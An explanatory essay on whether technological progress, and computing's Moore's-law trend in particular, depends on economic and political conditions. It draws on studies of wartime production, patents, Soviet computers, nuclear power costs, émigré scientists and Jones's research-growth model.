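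The response was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had been working closest to full capacity at the start of the war. Plants with idle machines and short shifts could meet new orders by running for longer, but those already running day and night had to find better ways of working. Busy plants were more likely to switch from nearly handmade production to production lines, although Ilzetzki calls his evidence on this suggestive. They also outsourced more work and limited absenteeism better.

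This is the opposite of the theory that firms should improve their methods in a slump, when engineers have less to do. Both can be true, since a firm may have more time to improve in a slump and more reason to in a boom. But Ilzetzki studied a young industry that had not yet moved to mass production. A modern chip factory that already runs around the clock may have no similarly large improvement left to make.

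His results also don't show whether experience or current demand raised productivity, because the two moved so closely together in these plants. In an earlier study of Boeing's Seattle plant, Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity stopped rising when Boeing cut production of the B-17 bomber, which suggests that current demand was responsible. The M-20 armoured car suggests that experience was, and Lafond and colleagues found that Mishina's result did not hold across their wider data. The distinction matters little to the claim that technological change is independent of economic and political conditions, since the government was deciding how many aircraft to buy in either case.

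### Demand and invention

Production data mostly show people getting better at making existing things. Economists have looked at patents to find out whether demand also affects invention.

Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) showed that patents for railroad equipment rose and fell with investment in railroads, and that changes in investment tended to come first. He concluded that inventors work on what they expect to sell. People kept patenting better horseshoes while horses were important for transport, and lost interest as engines replaced horses. The historian Nathan Rosenberg objected that demand can't explain when an invention becomes possible. People wanted cures for infectious diseases for centuries before anyone knew about bacteria.

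In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study eleven energy technologies, such as solar power and heat recovery. He found that patenting depended on both energy prices and how useful the existing knowledge in each field was to later inventors. A 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised these technologies' share of all patents by about 3.5 percent, and more than half of the effect came within five years. Oil embargoes and revolutions caused much of the rise in energy prices in the 1970s, so this is evidence that political events influenced what people invented.

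Walker Hanlon found a similar response in the nineteenth century, in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015). When the Union navy blockaded Southern ports during the American Civil War, British mills lost most of their American cotton and turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare for spinning. British patents for machines that did those jobs rose sharply, while other textile technologies saw no comparable rise. The increase came because the war had made the problem worth solving, not because inventors had discovered a new principle of cotton cleaning.

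Popp and Hanlon mainly show changes in the direction of invention, so the total amount of invention may have stayed the same. But a change in direction can still change how fast a single technology improves. If high demand for computers attracts engineers who would otherwise have designed aircraft, computing improves faster even if invention as a whole does not.

### What a time trend contains

Economists often call the time trend in these studies "exogenous", the word Jurvetson used for the growth of computing. In a regression, the word means only that the equation doesn't explain the trend, which is everything that steadily lowers cost and that the other terms don't capture. The trend may still depend heavily on the economy.

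In the imaginary pump factory, all progress would appear as a time trend, because none of it came from making pumps. But the trend would have slowed if a recession had closed the steel industry's laboratories, or if a government had stopped funding research on motors. Benefits that pass from one industry to another, which economists call spillovers, can make an industry's progress look independent of economic and political conditions when it depends on how those conditions affect other industries.

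Milk seems to be a real example. In the data that Lafond and Bailey's team used, dairy performance improved by about 2 percent a year for 78 years, while cumulative production grew by only about 0.7 percent a year. For Wright's law to explain this, each doubling of production would have to cut costs by more than 80 percent, which is hard to believe. Part of that figure comes from the team's rough estimate of how much milk farmers had produced before the data began. Still, farmers more likely benefited from breeding, feed and machinery that other people had developed, often with public money.

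Two studies that Lafond and colleagues cite suggest that a time trend can reflect other causes of improvement. Patrik Söderholm and Thomas Sundqvist studied renewable energy and found that, in analyses that also included research and development, a time trend tended to absorb the effect of the research. Byong-Hyong Bahk and Michael Gort studied new factories and found that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for the age of the equipment. The improvement over time apparently came from firms buying newer machines.

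The American war data have the same limitation. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer could not find monthly research spending for each product, and the government's research programme grew quickly during the war. They doubt that this explains their results, partly because military research often aimed at better weapons rather than cheaper ones. Even so, their trend of about 5 percent a year for the 523 products is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the progress that would have happened under any conditions.

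## Can governments hurry a technology or hold it back?

Governments can speed up or delay a technology within their own borders, sometimes by decades. It is harder to show that any government has changed how fast the world's best technology advances, because people elsewhere usually continue the work.

### Inventions with several inventors

People who think governments make little difference often point out that several people came up with many inventions independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed rival claims to the telephone on the same day in 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. At least six men claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is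 not the electric railroad inevitable?"

In *Convergence* (2010), a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly builds a much larger theory on such cases. He argues that technology develops along the same general path across "diverse political systems", whatever the local culture or natural resources. Historians count 23 inventors of the incandescent light bulb before Edison, so Kelly thinks somebody was bound to invent one, though not necessarily with Edison's particular design.

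This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had died in 1875, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, and hoped to sell to the same customers. A war or a slump that stopped Bell's work could have stopped Gray's too. Multiple invention is therefore very weak evidence of what happens when conditions change for all inventors at once.

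Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who collected 1,546 cases and counted how many had two inventors, three, four and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. This fits the idea that inventors are interchangeable, but it also implies that their number matters. Suppose each possible invention has three inventors per decade on average. By chance, 5 percent would have no inventor by the end of the decade, and 80 percent would have two or more. If a government halved the number of people at work, the average would fall to 1.5 and the share with no inventor would rise to 22 percent. Multiple invention would still be common, but the decade would produce 18 percent fewer inventions.

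The delay from losing one inventor is often short. Kelly cites a study by the economist Adam Jaffe of patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45 percent of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other. Such disputes arise only when rivals are close in time, so the typical gap is probably longer. Kelly himself accepts that relativity might have come ten years later without Einstein.

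His other evidence comes from prehistory, when the continents had little contact. He compared the order in which 53 inventions appeared in three separate regions and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere. This correlation does not measure speed. If one continent gets pottery, metal and writing in 6000, 4000 and 3000 BC, and another gets them in the same order five thousand years later, the correlation is still 1. Collins, in *Kelly’s What Technology Wants*, also doubts that similar paths prove the outcome was inevitable, since people who start in similar places may all find the same nearby solution and miss others.

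Kelly's best example is the physics of nuclear reactors, because wartime secrecy kept the researchers apart. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the same formula for a chain reaction at about the same time. Only two of them used it in their experiments, and only one of those went on to build a bomb during the war, with about $2 billion from the American government.

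Ogburn also thought social conditions mattered. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923), he wrote that change comes in jumps and that vested interests are one of the things that hold it back. Kelly likewise lists funds among the things a discovery needs. On his blog, The Technium, he writes that calling an invention "inevitable" can mean either that someone will build it or that it will come into wide use. Somebody will eventually build one of almost anything, he says, including a jetpack, but few inventions come into wide use.

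The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more careful version of the idea in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He suggests that even if nobody funds a particular line of research, general progress will in time make it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

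The conjecture could still be false, because some possible technology might always remain too difficult, or people might never develop one that they could have. The conjecture also contains no dates, so a capability could arrive in 2040 or 2940 and fit it equally well. Bostrom says his view allows technology to depend on economic and social factors, and that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might have come at a very different time, or never. His view is therefore consistent with a government delaying a technology by centuries.

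### Computers in the Soviet Union

Soviet computing began only slightly behind American computing. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev had its first electronic computer, MESM, in regular use by the end of 1951. His BESM-6 of 1967 could perform about a million operations per second, but the American CDC 6600 of 1964 was about three times as fast.

| Soviet computer | In use | Comparable American computer | In use |
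|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | 1951 | SEAC | 1950 |
| BESM-6 | 1967 | CDC 6600 | 1964 |
| ES series | 1972 | IBM System/360 | 1965 |

At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360 with the ES series, machines that could run programs written for the IBM computers (Davis and Goodman, *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, 1978). By the time the first ones were ready, IBM was already selling its next generation. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing fell by 30 percent a year in 1965–75. At that rate, a country seven years behind pays about twelve times as much for the same calculation.

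Three pairs of machines are too few to measure a trend, and comparing prototypes understates the gap, which was larger in mass production. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and gave military computing high priority, so a lack of talent or interest doesn't explain the gap well. Its planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets, so factories had little reason to improve their machines or support the people using them. Western governments also restricted exports of advanced equipment to the Soviet Union from 1949. Historians can't easily separate the effects of these two causes, but both are political and economic conditions.

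Copying can also make a country's progress look less dependent on economic and political conditions than it is. A country that always copies machines seven years after they appear improves at the same percentage rate as the country it copies, so someone who looked only at the rate would conclude that its economic system made no difference. The Soviet lag does not show on Jurvetson's chart because the record-setting machines came from elsewhere.

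### Nuclear power after the 1960s

Nuclear power got cheaper until about 1970 as the world built more of it, then became more expensive in most countries. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) calculated how much the cost of building a plant changed each time the world's total nuclear capacity doubled. He used inflation-adjusted "overnight" costs, which leave out interest.

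| Country | Change per doubling before the turning point | Change per doubling after it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% fall | 94% rise |
| France | 34% fall | 28% rise |
| Germany | 28% fall | 82% rise |
| Japan | 35% fall | 56% rise |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 33% fall |

Lang estimated that if the early trends had continued, nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does. This is probably far too optimistic. He assumes that costs would have kept falling at the early rate through several more doublings of cumulative production. And as the evidence on learning rates showed, a correlation between cost and cumulative production need not mean that building more lowers the cost.

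The early fall in construction costs is also disputed. Lang's data come from Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Ted Nordhaus, not William Nordhaus, the economist who studied computing). In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accuse that team of cherry-picking and of including misleading figures for early experimental and demonstration reactors. Small first-of-a-kind reactors are expensive per unit of power, so including them makes the early fall look steeper. American manufacturers also sold some of the first large plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, which makes plants from the cheapest years look cheaper to build than they were.

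The later rise is much less doubtful. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power by a group that researches the future of AI, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction, which could force builders to redo finished work, such as breaking up poured concrete to move a pipe.

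Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, also considers the rise in cost a policy choice. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and later opened had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident. Overnight cost excludes interest, so Pielke attributes the difference to rework and redesign. The later reactors were also larger and more complicated on average, so the accident may not explain the whole difference. Some of the extra money presumably bought safety, but that spending looks like technological decline when progress is measured by cost per kilowatt.

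Nuclear regulation in the United States changed for political reasons. Until the 1970s, the electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly committee in Congress largely controlled nuclear policy. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up this arrangement. The utilities also had economic problems, because electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and borrowing became expensive. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, and later cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Whatever the exact mix of causes, the pace of nuclear power's development depended on political and economic conditions.

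Other governments got different results. France responded to the oil crisis by building reactors quickly, without a public or parliamentary debate, and eventually got about 70 percent of its electricity from them. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that China had halved its construction costs and then kept them stable. They credit steady regulation, domestic suppliers and standard designs, all of which the Chinese government promoted.

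Subsidies alone did much less in the United States. According to AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, the subsidies that Congress passed in 2005 led builders to start four reactors. They abandoned two, and the other two opened in 2023 and 2024, late and far over budget. By then few American firms had recently built a reactor. A government that has held a technology back for thirty years can't restore its former pace with subsidies alone.

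### Scientists driven out of Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the civil service, which included university professors. Nearly a fifth of Germany's university mathematicians lost their posts within about two years. The University of Göttingen, then one of the best places in the world for mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians.

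The economist Fabian Waldinger used these dismissals to study what scientists contribute to their departments. A department that loses people for bad work would probably have declined anyway, but the Nazis dismissed people mainly for their ancestry. He could therefore compare departments that had employed many Jewish scientists with those that had employed few.

In *Quality Matters* (2010), he found that doctoral students in mathematics did much worse after their department lost its best professors. A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality, roughly the typical difference between departments, cut a student's chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing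 10 percent of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted for decades, partly because weakened departments hired weaker scientists.

But Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no sign that the scientists who stayed published less after losing colleagues in the same department. The damage came from losing those colleagues' own work and the teaching they would have given students. Another country can therefore more easily gain what Germany lost if those scientists move there.

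Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, studied the chemists who went to the United States. It found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow in America, so the paper also looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again found a substantial increase. The émigrés mostly brought new inventors into their fields, while the inventors already there did not become noticeably more productive.

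Those new inventors may have come from other fields, so total American invention could have risen by less than 31 percent, even in chemistry. The effect on the world is even harder to estimate. The world lost the work that scientists would have done if the Nazis had not murdered them or if they had found another research post. Other scientists may have achieved more in the United States than they would have in Germany, because they had better equipment and more students.

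### Deliberate restraint

The Nazi government was not trying to slow science down. To see whether people can deliberately hold a technology back, AI Impacts looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held off because it might harm others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three cases in detail: nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering.

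Some countries have held back nuclear power for decades. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had closed its four plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided that year to phase out nuclear power and closed its last reactors in April 2023. Such decisions can be reversed, as when Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

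In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, which can be much faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. Since the 1970s, ethical objections and the review boards that enforce them have kept such trials rare, with at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. Nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that challenge trials might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner. But the American government sped the vaccines up by paying for factories before clinical trials had finished.

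Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit by mid-century at $1–10 trillion a year. Climate scientists mostly opposed even research on it. In 2006, 32 years after the idea first appeared, the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published a paper that broke this taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The technique has not been deployed, though in 2025 the British research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for a programme that includes small outdoor experiments.

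Korzekwa thinks strong social disapproval works best alongside enforceable rules, as with nuclear reactors, which nobody can build in secret. He also points out that the public blames regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. In geoengineering, a fairly small group of scientists held back research across borders without a law, so one respected member could end the taboo. Restricting a technology's use can also limit what people learn about it. A country that builds no reactors doesn't learn to build them more cheaply, and one that permits no experiments doesn't find out whether the experiments are safe.

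AI Impacts set out to find examples of restraint, so its list shows that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Korzekwa's own biggest doubt is whether anyone was strongly tempted to develop the technologies on it. A technology is easier to hold back when its developer can't charge for most of its benefits. For example, a utility that replaces a coal plant with a reactor cannot charge its neighbours for cleaner air, and no company could collect the trillions that a cooler planet might be worth. Computing is very different because a firm that develops a faster chip can quickly sell it.

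### When rivals can take over

Suppose the leading country in some technology is three years ahead of its nearest rival and stops work completely. The world's best technology doesn't improve for three years, until the rival catches up, and then it improves at the rival's pace. If the rival is equally good at research, the only effect is a three-year delay.

The calculation assumes that the rival can advance without the leader, which is often wrong. Soviet engineers were about seven years behind IBM when they copied the System/360. If IBM had stopped in 1965, they would have had nothing new to copy, and would probably have needed far more than seven years to go beyond that machine. Similarly, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says those vaccines were less effective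 because the best medical research was still in the West.

Nuclear power is the best evidence that political and economic conditions can slow a technology almost everywhere. When Lang wrote in 2017, the world was adding nuclear capacity more slowly than in 1972. China eventually emerged as a substitute for the United States. Nye, in *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, expects that it could overtake the United States in nuclear capacity before 2030, about half a century after American utilities stopped ordering reactors. Rivals took so long partly because many countries turned against nuclear power within about twenty years of one another, and because coal and gas could generate electricity instead. No comparable group of countries has turned against computing, so computing's record can't show how long a rival would then take to replace the leader.

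## Why are long trends smooth if conditions matter?

A technology that depends heavily on funding can still improve at a steady rate for decades, as long as the funding keeps growing. Funding for computing did keep growing, and chip companies also hired more researchers, planned their progress years ahead and switched to new methods when old ones reached their limits. When one company or country fell behind, another usually took over. We should therefore expect a fairly smooth trend even if conditions matter a lot, unless they change sharply, almost everywhere and for a long time.

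### More researchers for each doubling

From 1971 to 2010, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years. This is growth of 41 percent a year, or 35 percent at the continuously compounded rate that growth economists usually use. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research this took by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay alone would not count as more research. By the mid-2010s, doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

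An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers over about 43 years is roughly 7 percent a year. Density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took about 15 percent more researchers than the one before. The percentage improvement per researcher fell by about 94 percent, yet density kept doubling at a steady rate.

The steady rise in chip density probably depended on an economic condition, a market that kept expanding. As chips got cheaper, people found more uses for them, and the growing sales could pay for more research. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, reports that chipmaking grew from 0.04 percent of American output in 1958 to 0.77 percent in 1997. An ordinary recession barely interrupts that kind of expansion. The 4 percent cut that American companies made in their research budgets between 2008 and 2010 is tiny next to that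 18-fold increase.

The chip record can't prove that the extra researchers were necessary, because research and density both grew exponentially. Moore's and Wright's laws are hard to tell apart for the same reason. A defender of the independence claim could say that density would have grown by 35 percent a year anyway and that companies spent their rising profits on engineers they didn't need. This is hard to believe of companies that competed fiercely on cost. It also fits badly with the evidence on cotton machinery, energy patents and wartime contracts, where inventors clearly responded to money and demand. Still, we can't tell from the chip data alone how much a given cut in research would have slowed progress.

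Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the records of individual companies. Across the American economy, total factor productivity (TFP) growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, even though the number of researchers has risen enormously.

### A schedule for the chip industry

Chipmakers also tried to keep to Moore's law. A new generation of chips needs new machines for printing circuit patterns with light, new materials, and new ways of etching and cleaning, and a company gains little from having one of these early if the others are not ready. In 1992, the American industry's trade association began to coordinate a shared plan. According to ITRS (2001), the plan's international successor, the American version looked 15 years ahead and was published three times before Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the United States as sponsors.

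A shared schedule can smooth out disturbances. Suppose a recession puts a company six months behind on a generation of chips that should take three years. If the company expects its rivals to be on time, it has a strong reason to add engineers and finish the next generation in two and a half years to get back on schedule. A company that is ahead of schedule may have to wait for its suppliers. The trend stays straight because people keep adjusting their effort, which requires money.

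Flamm calculated how a regular schedule affects costs. A new generation of printing equipment arrived about every three years and made the smallest features on a chip 30 percent narrower. The area of each component therefore shrank by about half, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. If a given area of silicon costs the same to process, the cost of each component halves every three years, which is a fall of 21 percent a year.

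Actual prices fell faster than this on average, but much less regularly. The table shows Flamm's figures for the yearly fall in quality-adjusted prices.

| Period | Memory chips | Microprocessors |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1985 | 40% | 38% |
| 1985–1994 | 20% | 27% |
| Early 1990s to late 1995 | 12% | 47% |
| Late 1995 to late 1990s | 64% | 62% |

Flamm calls 1985–95 an exceptional decade, with trade disputes, active government intervention and, near the end, a burst of demand for personal computers. He doesn't separate their effects, and prices also move with profit margins. Still, the figures show that a long-run average can easily hide changes of pace. Memory prices fell by 12 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and then by 64 percent a year until 1998. Someone who compared only the first and last of those prices would find an average fall of 38 percent a year, almost the same as in 1975–85,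 and might miss both the slowdown and the speedup.

A trend can also look smooth because people change the prediction or what they measure. Mollick (2006) argues that Moore's law looks like one accurate prediction because several different predictions replaced one another. In 1965, Moore said the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975, he expected this to slow to every two years by about 1980, once designers had run out of clever ways to use the space on a chip. He was counting on a new kind of memory chip to keep up the old pace until then, but background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once. By the early 1980s, people were also applying the law to memory chips, the densest available, and leaving out microprocessors, which would have fallen below the trend line.

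Moore himself agreed that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law* describes the law as anything but inevitable and gives some of the credit to free-market incentives. This evidence is mostly testimony from people close to the industry, and there is no chip industry that worked without a schedule to compare it with. The formal plans also began in 1992, so they can't explain the two decades of steady doubling before that, although the informal expectation might. A target also only helps where large improvements are physically possible. Carmakers, for example, could not double fuel economy every two years just by agreeing to do it.

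### New methods for old

Most technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then level off as they approach a limit. On a chart, this makes an S-shaped curve. If a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, the best available performance can keep rising at a fairly steady rate even though each technology eventually stops improving.

Processor clock speed, which sets how often a processor can perform a step, reached such a limit. It rose from about 5 million ticks a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, doubling roughly every two years, then levelled off at around 3.5 billion because faster chips would have overheated. Manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead, so total calculations per second kept rising. This helped some programs more than others. If a tenth of a program's work has to be done in sequence, the program can never run more than ten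 times as fast, however many processors share the rest.

Several sources of progress can also overlap. Moore calculated in 1975 that components per chip had increased about 65,000-fold since 1960. By Flamm's account, Moore attributed a factor of 32 to packing components more densely, 20 to making chips larger, and the remaining 100 or so to cleverer design. When Moore thought the gains from design were running out, he forecast that growth would slow but not stop.

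Kurzweil treats the arrival of each new technology as part of the pattern, but a replacement does not have to arrive on time. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a general-purpose computer in the 1840s, but people made almost no progress towards building one for the next century. Demand can bring a replacement forward. For example, scientists understood magnetic storage long before the transistor, but few people needed it. Engineers developed the hard disk once processors became fast enough to need a lot of permanent storage. If new methods arrive when there is enough demand for them, a regular series of new technologies is itself partly a result of economic conditions.

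Long trends also look smooth because they combine many separate improvements, so bad luck in any one of them has little effect on the total. Suppose a hundred teams work on different parts of chipmaking, and each team's yearly progress typically differs from the average by 20 percentage points. If their luck is independent, the average for all hundred typically varies by only 2 points. A worldwide slump affects all the teams at once, so averaging doesn't hide it. This kind of smoothness is evidence that single technical failures matter little, but not evidence about the effect of depressions.

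### Rivals take over

The companies on the chip chart kept changing. Early leaders such as Fairchild Semiconductor gave way to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and Flamm notes that the American share of world chip production fell from the vast bulk in 1965 to about a third by 2000. Ideas also cross borders, so a small country's technology can improve much faster than its own researchers could improve it alone.

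The worldwide trend can survive local trouble because other firms can take over the work. If one of five equal chipmakers goes bankrupt, research falls by a fifth at first, but the other four can win its customers and hire its engineers. But if demand for chips halves everywhere, no chipmaker has a reason to expand. Since the 1960s, the chip industry has had many bankruptcies and national setbacks, but worldwide demand for computing has never collapsed. Its history is therefore a much better test of whether particular firms matter than of whether economic conditions do.

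### Jones's equation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford and a member of Bloom's team, built a model that explains how steady growth can depend on research. Earlier models implied that growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises. As Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out, this had not happened in industrialized countries. His alternative was:

New ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

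A is the level of technology, which Jones thinks of as the stock of ideas. L is research input, the number of researchers. δ is a constant that sets the scale. λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas, and if λ is 0.5, doubling them produces only 41 percent more. β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0, a researcher raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. If β is 1, a researcher adds the same fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology improves.

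Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

When β is above zero, technology's own rise pulls its growth rate down, and more researchers push it up. The rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel out, which happens when:

Growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of L) / β

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) sets λ to 1 and estimates β at about 0.2 for chips. If research grows 7 percent a year, chip density then grows 7 / 0.2, or 35 percent a year. Jones estimated β from these same two growth rates, so the 35 percent isn't a successful prediction. He estimates a β of about 3 for the American economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. A β of 3 means that each time technology doubles, the next 1 percent of improvement takes eight times as much research.

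The formula also shows why many policies have level effects rather than growth effects. If a government permanently doubles the share of the population working in research, growth jumps, but further improvement soon gets harder as technology advances, and growth drifts back to its old rate. Technology stays permanently higher than it would have been. The growth rate changes permanently only if research input, L, *grows* at a different rate. L can't outgrow the population forever if people do all the research, but it could if machines did the research.

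Growth can take a long time to drift back. Jones calculates that after a boost doubles technology's growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway back if β is 3, but 203 years if β is 0.2. The return is quicker in a field that normally grows faster. If normal growth is 35 percent a year, the 203 years become about six.

### A five-year slump

We can use the same equation to work out the effect of a slump. In the simplest case, λ and β are both 1 and research input grows by 4 percent a year, so technology also grows by 4 percent. Suppose research input is halved for five years and then returns to its old path.

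If technology starts at 100, it would have reached 122 after five years without the slump. With half the researchers, it gains only half of those 22 points and reaches 111. That is growth of about 2.1 percent a year, and it leaves technology 9 percent below its path. Technology never regains the missing 11 points, but they become a smaller share of the total as it grows. Twenty years after the slump, technology would have been at 272, and 11 points is 4 percent of that. After fifty years it would have been at 902, and the gap is about 1 percent. Price's missing physics papers are likewise a fixed loss in a growing total.

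The table compares this with two other cases. In one, β is 0, so progress never gets harder, and a constant number of researchers produces 4 percent growth. The other uses Jones's estimate for chips. Each cell shows how far technology is below its path, with the delay in brackets.

| Time | β = 1, research growing 4% a year | β = 0, constant research | Chips: β = 0.2, research growing 7% a year |
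|---|---|---|---|
| End of the slump | 9% (2.4 years) | 9.5% (2.5 years) | 55% (2.3 years) |
| 20 years later | 4% (1 year) | 9.5% (2.5 years) | 17% (6 months) |
| 50 years later | 1% (4 months) | 9.5% (2.5 years) | 2% (3 weeks) |

If β is 0, the loss is permanent, because each later improvement is a percentage of the reduced level. Bloom and colleagues give good reason to reject this case for chips. With β at 0 and λ at 1, an 18-fold rise in research should have made chip density grow 18 times as fast, but its growth rate hardly changed.

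In the chip example, halving research for five years leaves chips less than half as dense as they would have been, which would be a disaster for the industry. Yet the delay is little more than two years, too short to stand out on Jurvetson's chart, and most of it disappears within a generation. So a technology can depend entirely on research spending and still return almost to its old trend line after a severe slump.

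This recovery assumes that research returns to its old path, not just its old growth rate. If research stays 10 percent below that path permanently, technology in the first example also ends up 10 percent lower. This could easily happen after a banking crisis, since Cerra and Saxena found that output regains very little of its loss, and research budgets depend partly on output. The example also assumes that laboratories can rehire people who still have the necessary skills. If the growth of research slows permanently from 4 to 2 percent a year, technology's long-run growth halves as well. So under this equation, temporary shocks will be hard to see on a long chart, but there is no reason to expect steady progress through a lasting slowdown in research.

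### Why American incomes followed a straight line

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, found this puzzling because Americans had been spending more years in school and putting more of their effort into research. Either change should have raised growth temporarily, but growth stayed steady, as though the economy had settled into its normal rate.

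His later accounts of growth suggest that it had not settled. In the 2021 paper, Jones divides the 2 percentage points of yearly growth since 1950 roughly as follows: 0.7 points from the rising share of people in research, 0.5 from education, 0.3 from better use of workers' talents as discrimination declined, 0.2 from a larger share of the population working, and only 0.3 from population growth. All of these except population growth have to stop eventually. Schooling, for example, rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but it has already levelled off for recent generations.

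Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The figure for better use of talent is very uncertain, and the split between population and the research share depends on a value he assumed. But if he is roughly right, growth followed a very straight line even though more than 80 percent of it came from temporary causes, several of which depended on political decisions about schools and discrimination. Someone who extended the line in 1950 would have forecast well without knowing any of this, but would have no warning when the temporary causes ran out.

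### Could a different history have broken the trend?

Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues proposed using imagined histories to test Moore's law and similar models, and Armstrong has explained the test in more detail. One way to apply it is to imagine that the historical data the model uses were different but the real prospects of what it predicts were the same. The other is to imagine different prospects with the same data. If either is easy to imagine, the model has probably missed the actual causes.

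Armstrong thinks a model by the economist Robin Hanson fails. Hanson treats the development of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth, and uses their timing to predict another jump about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, probably driven by AI or computer copies of human brains. Armstrong imagines a world with many more animals suitable for farming. Agriculture might have begun much earlier there, which would change Hanson's date, but the number of such animals doesn't obviously affect how hard it is to copy a brain. He also imagines a world where human brains are much easier to preserve and scan. Copies might then have come decades ago, after exactly the same history of farming and industry.

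Armstrong rejects Kurzweil's broad law for similar reasons. Its data run from the evolution of life to modern computers, so a few asteroids or a different climate would have changed them greatly. This objection doesn't apply to Kurzweil's chart of computing, which is much closer to Moore's law. Armstrong thinks Moore's law is less sensitive to such changes. He imagines Intel going bankrupt early, silicon being scarce, or nobody discovering how to print circuits with light, and none of these clearly breaks the trend.

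Commenters on Armstrong's essay objected that he had tested Moore's law more gently than the other two models, using only business failures and missing inventions rather than asteroids and continental drift. He replied that a model covering billions of years already includes asteroids and mass extinctions, so it should hold through a few more. For Moore's law, he thought the fair equivalent was an economic disaster, and real ones seemed not to have disrupted it. He did suggest that a worldwide communist takeover might break it, since communist countries seemed not to have had a Moore's law of their own, and the Soviet record supports him on this.

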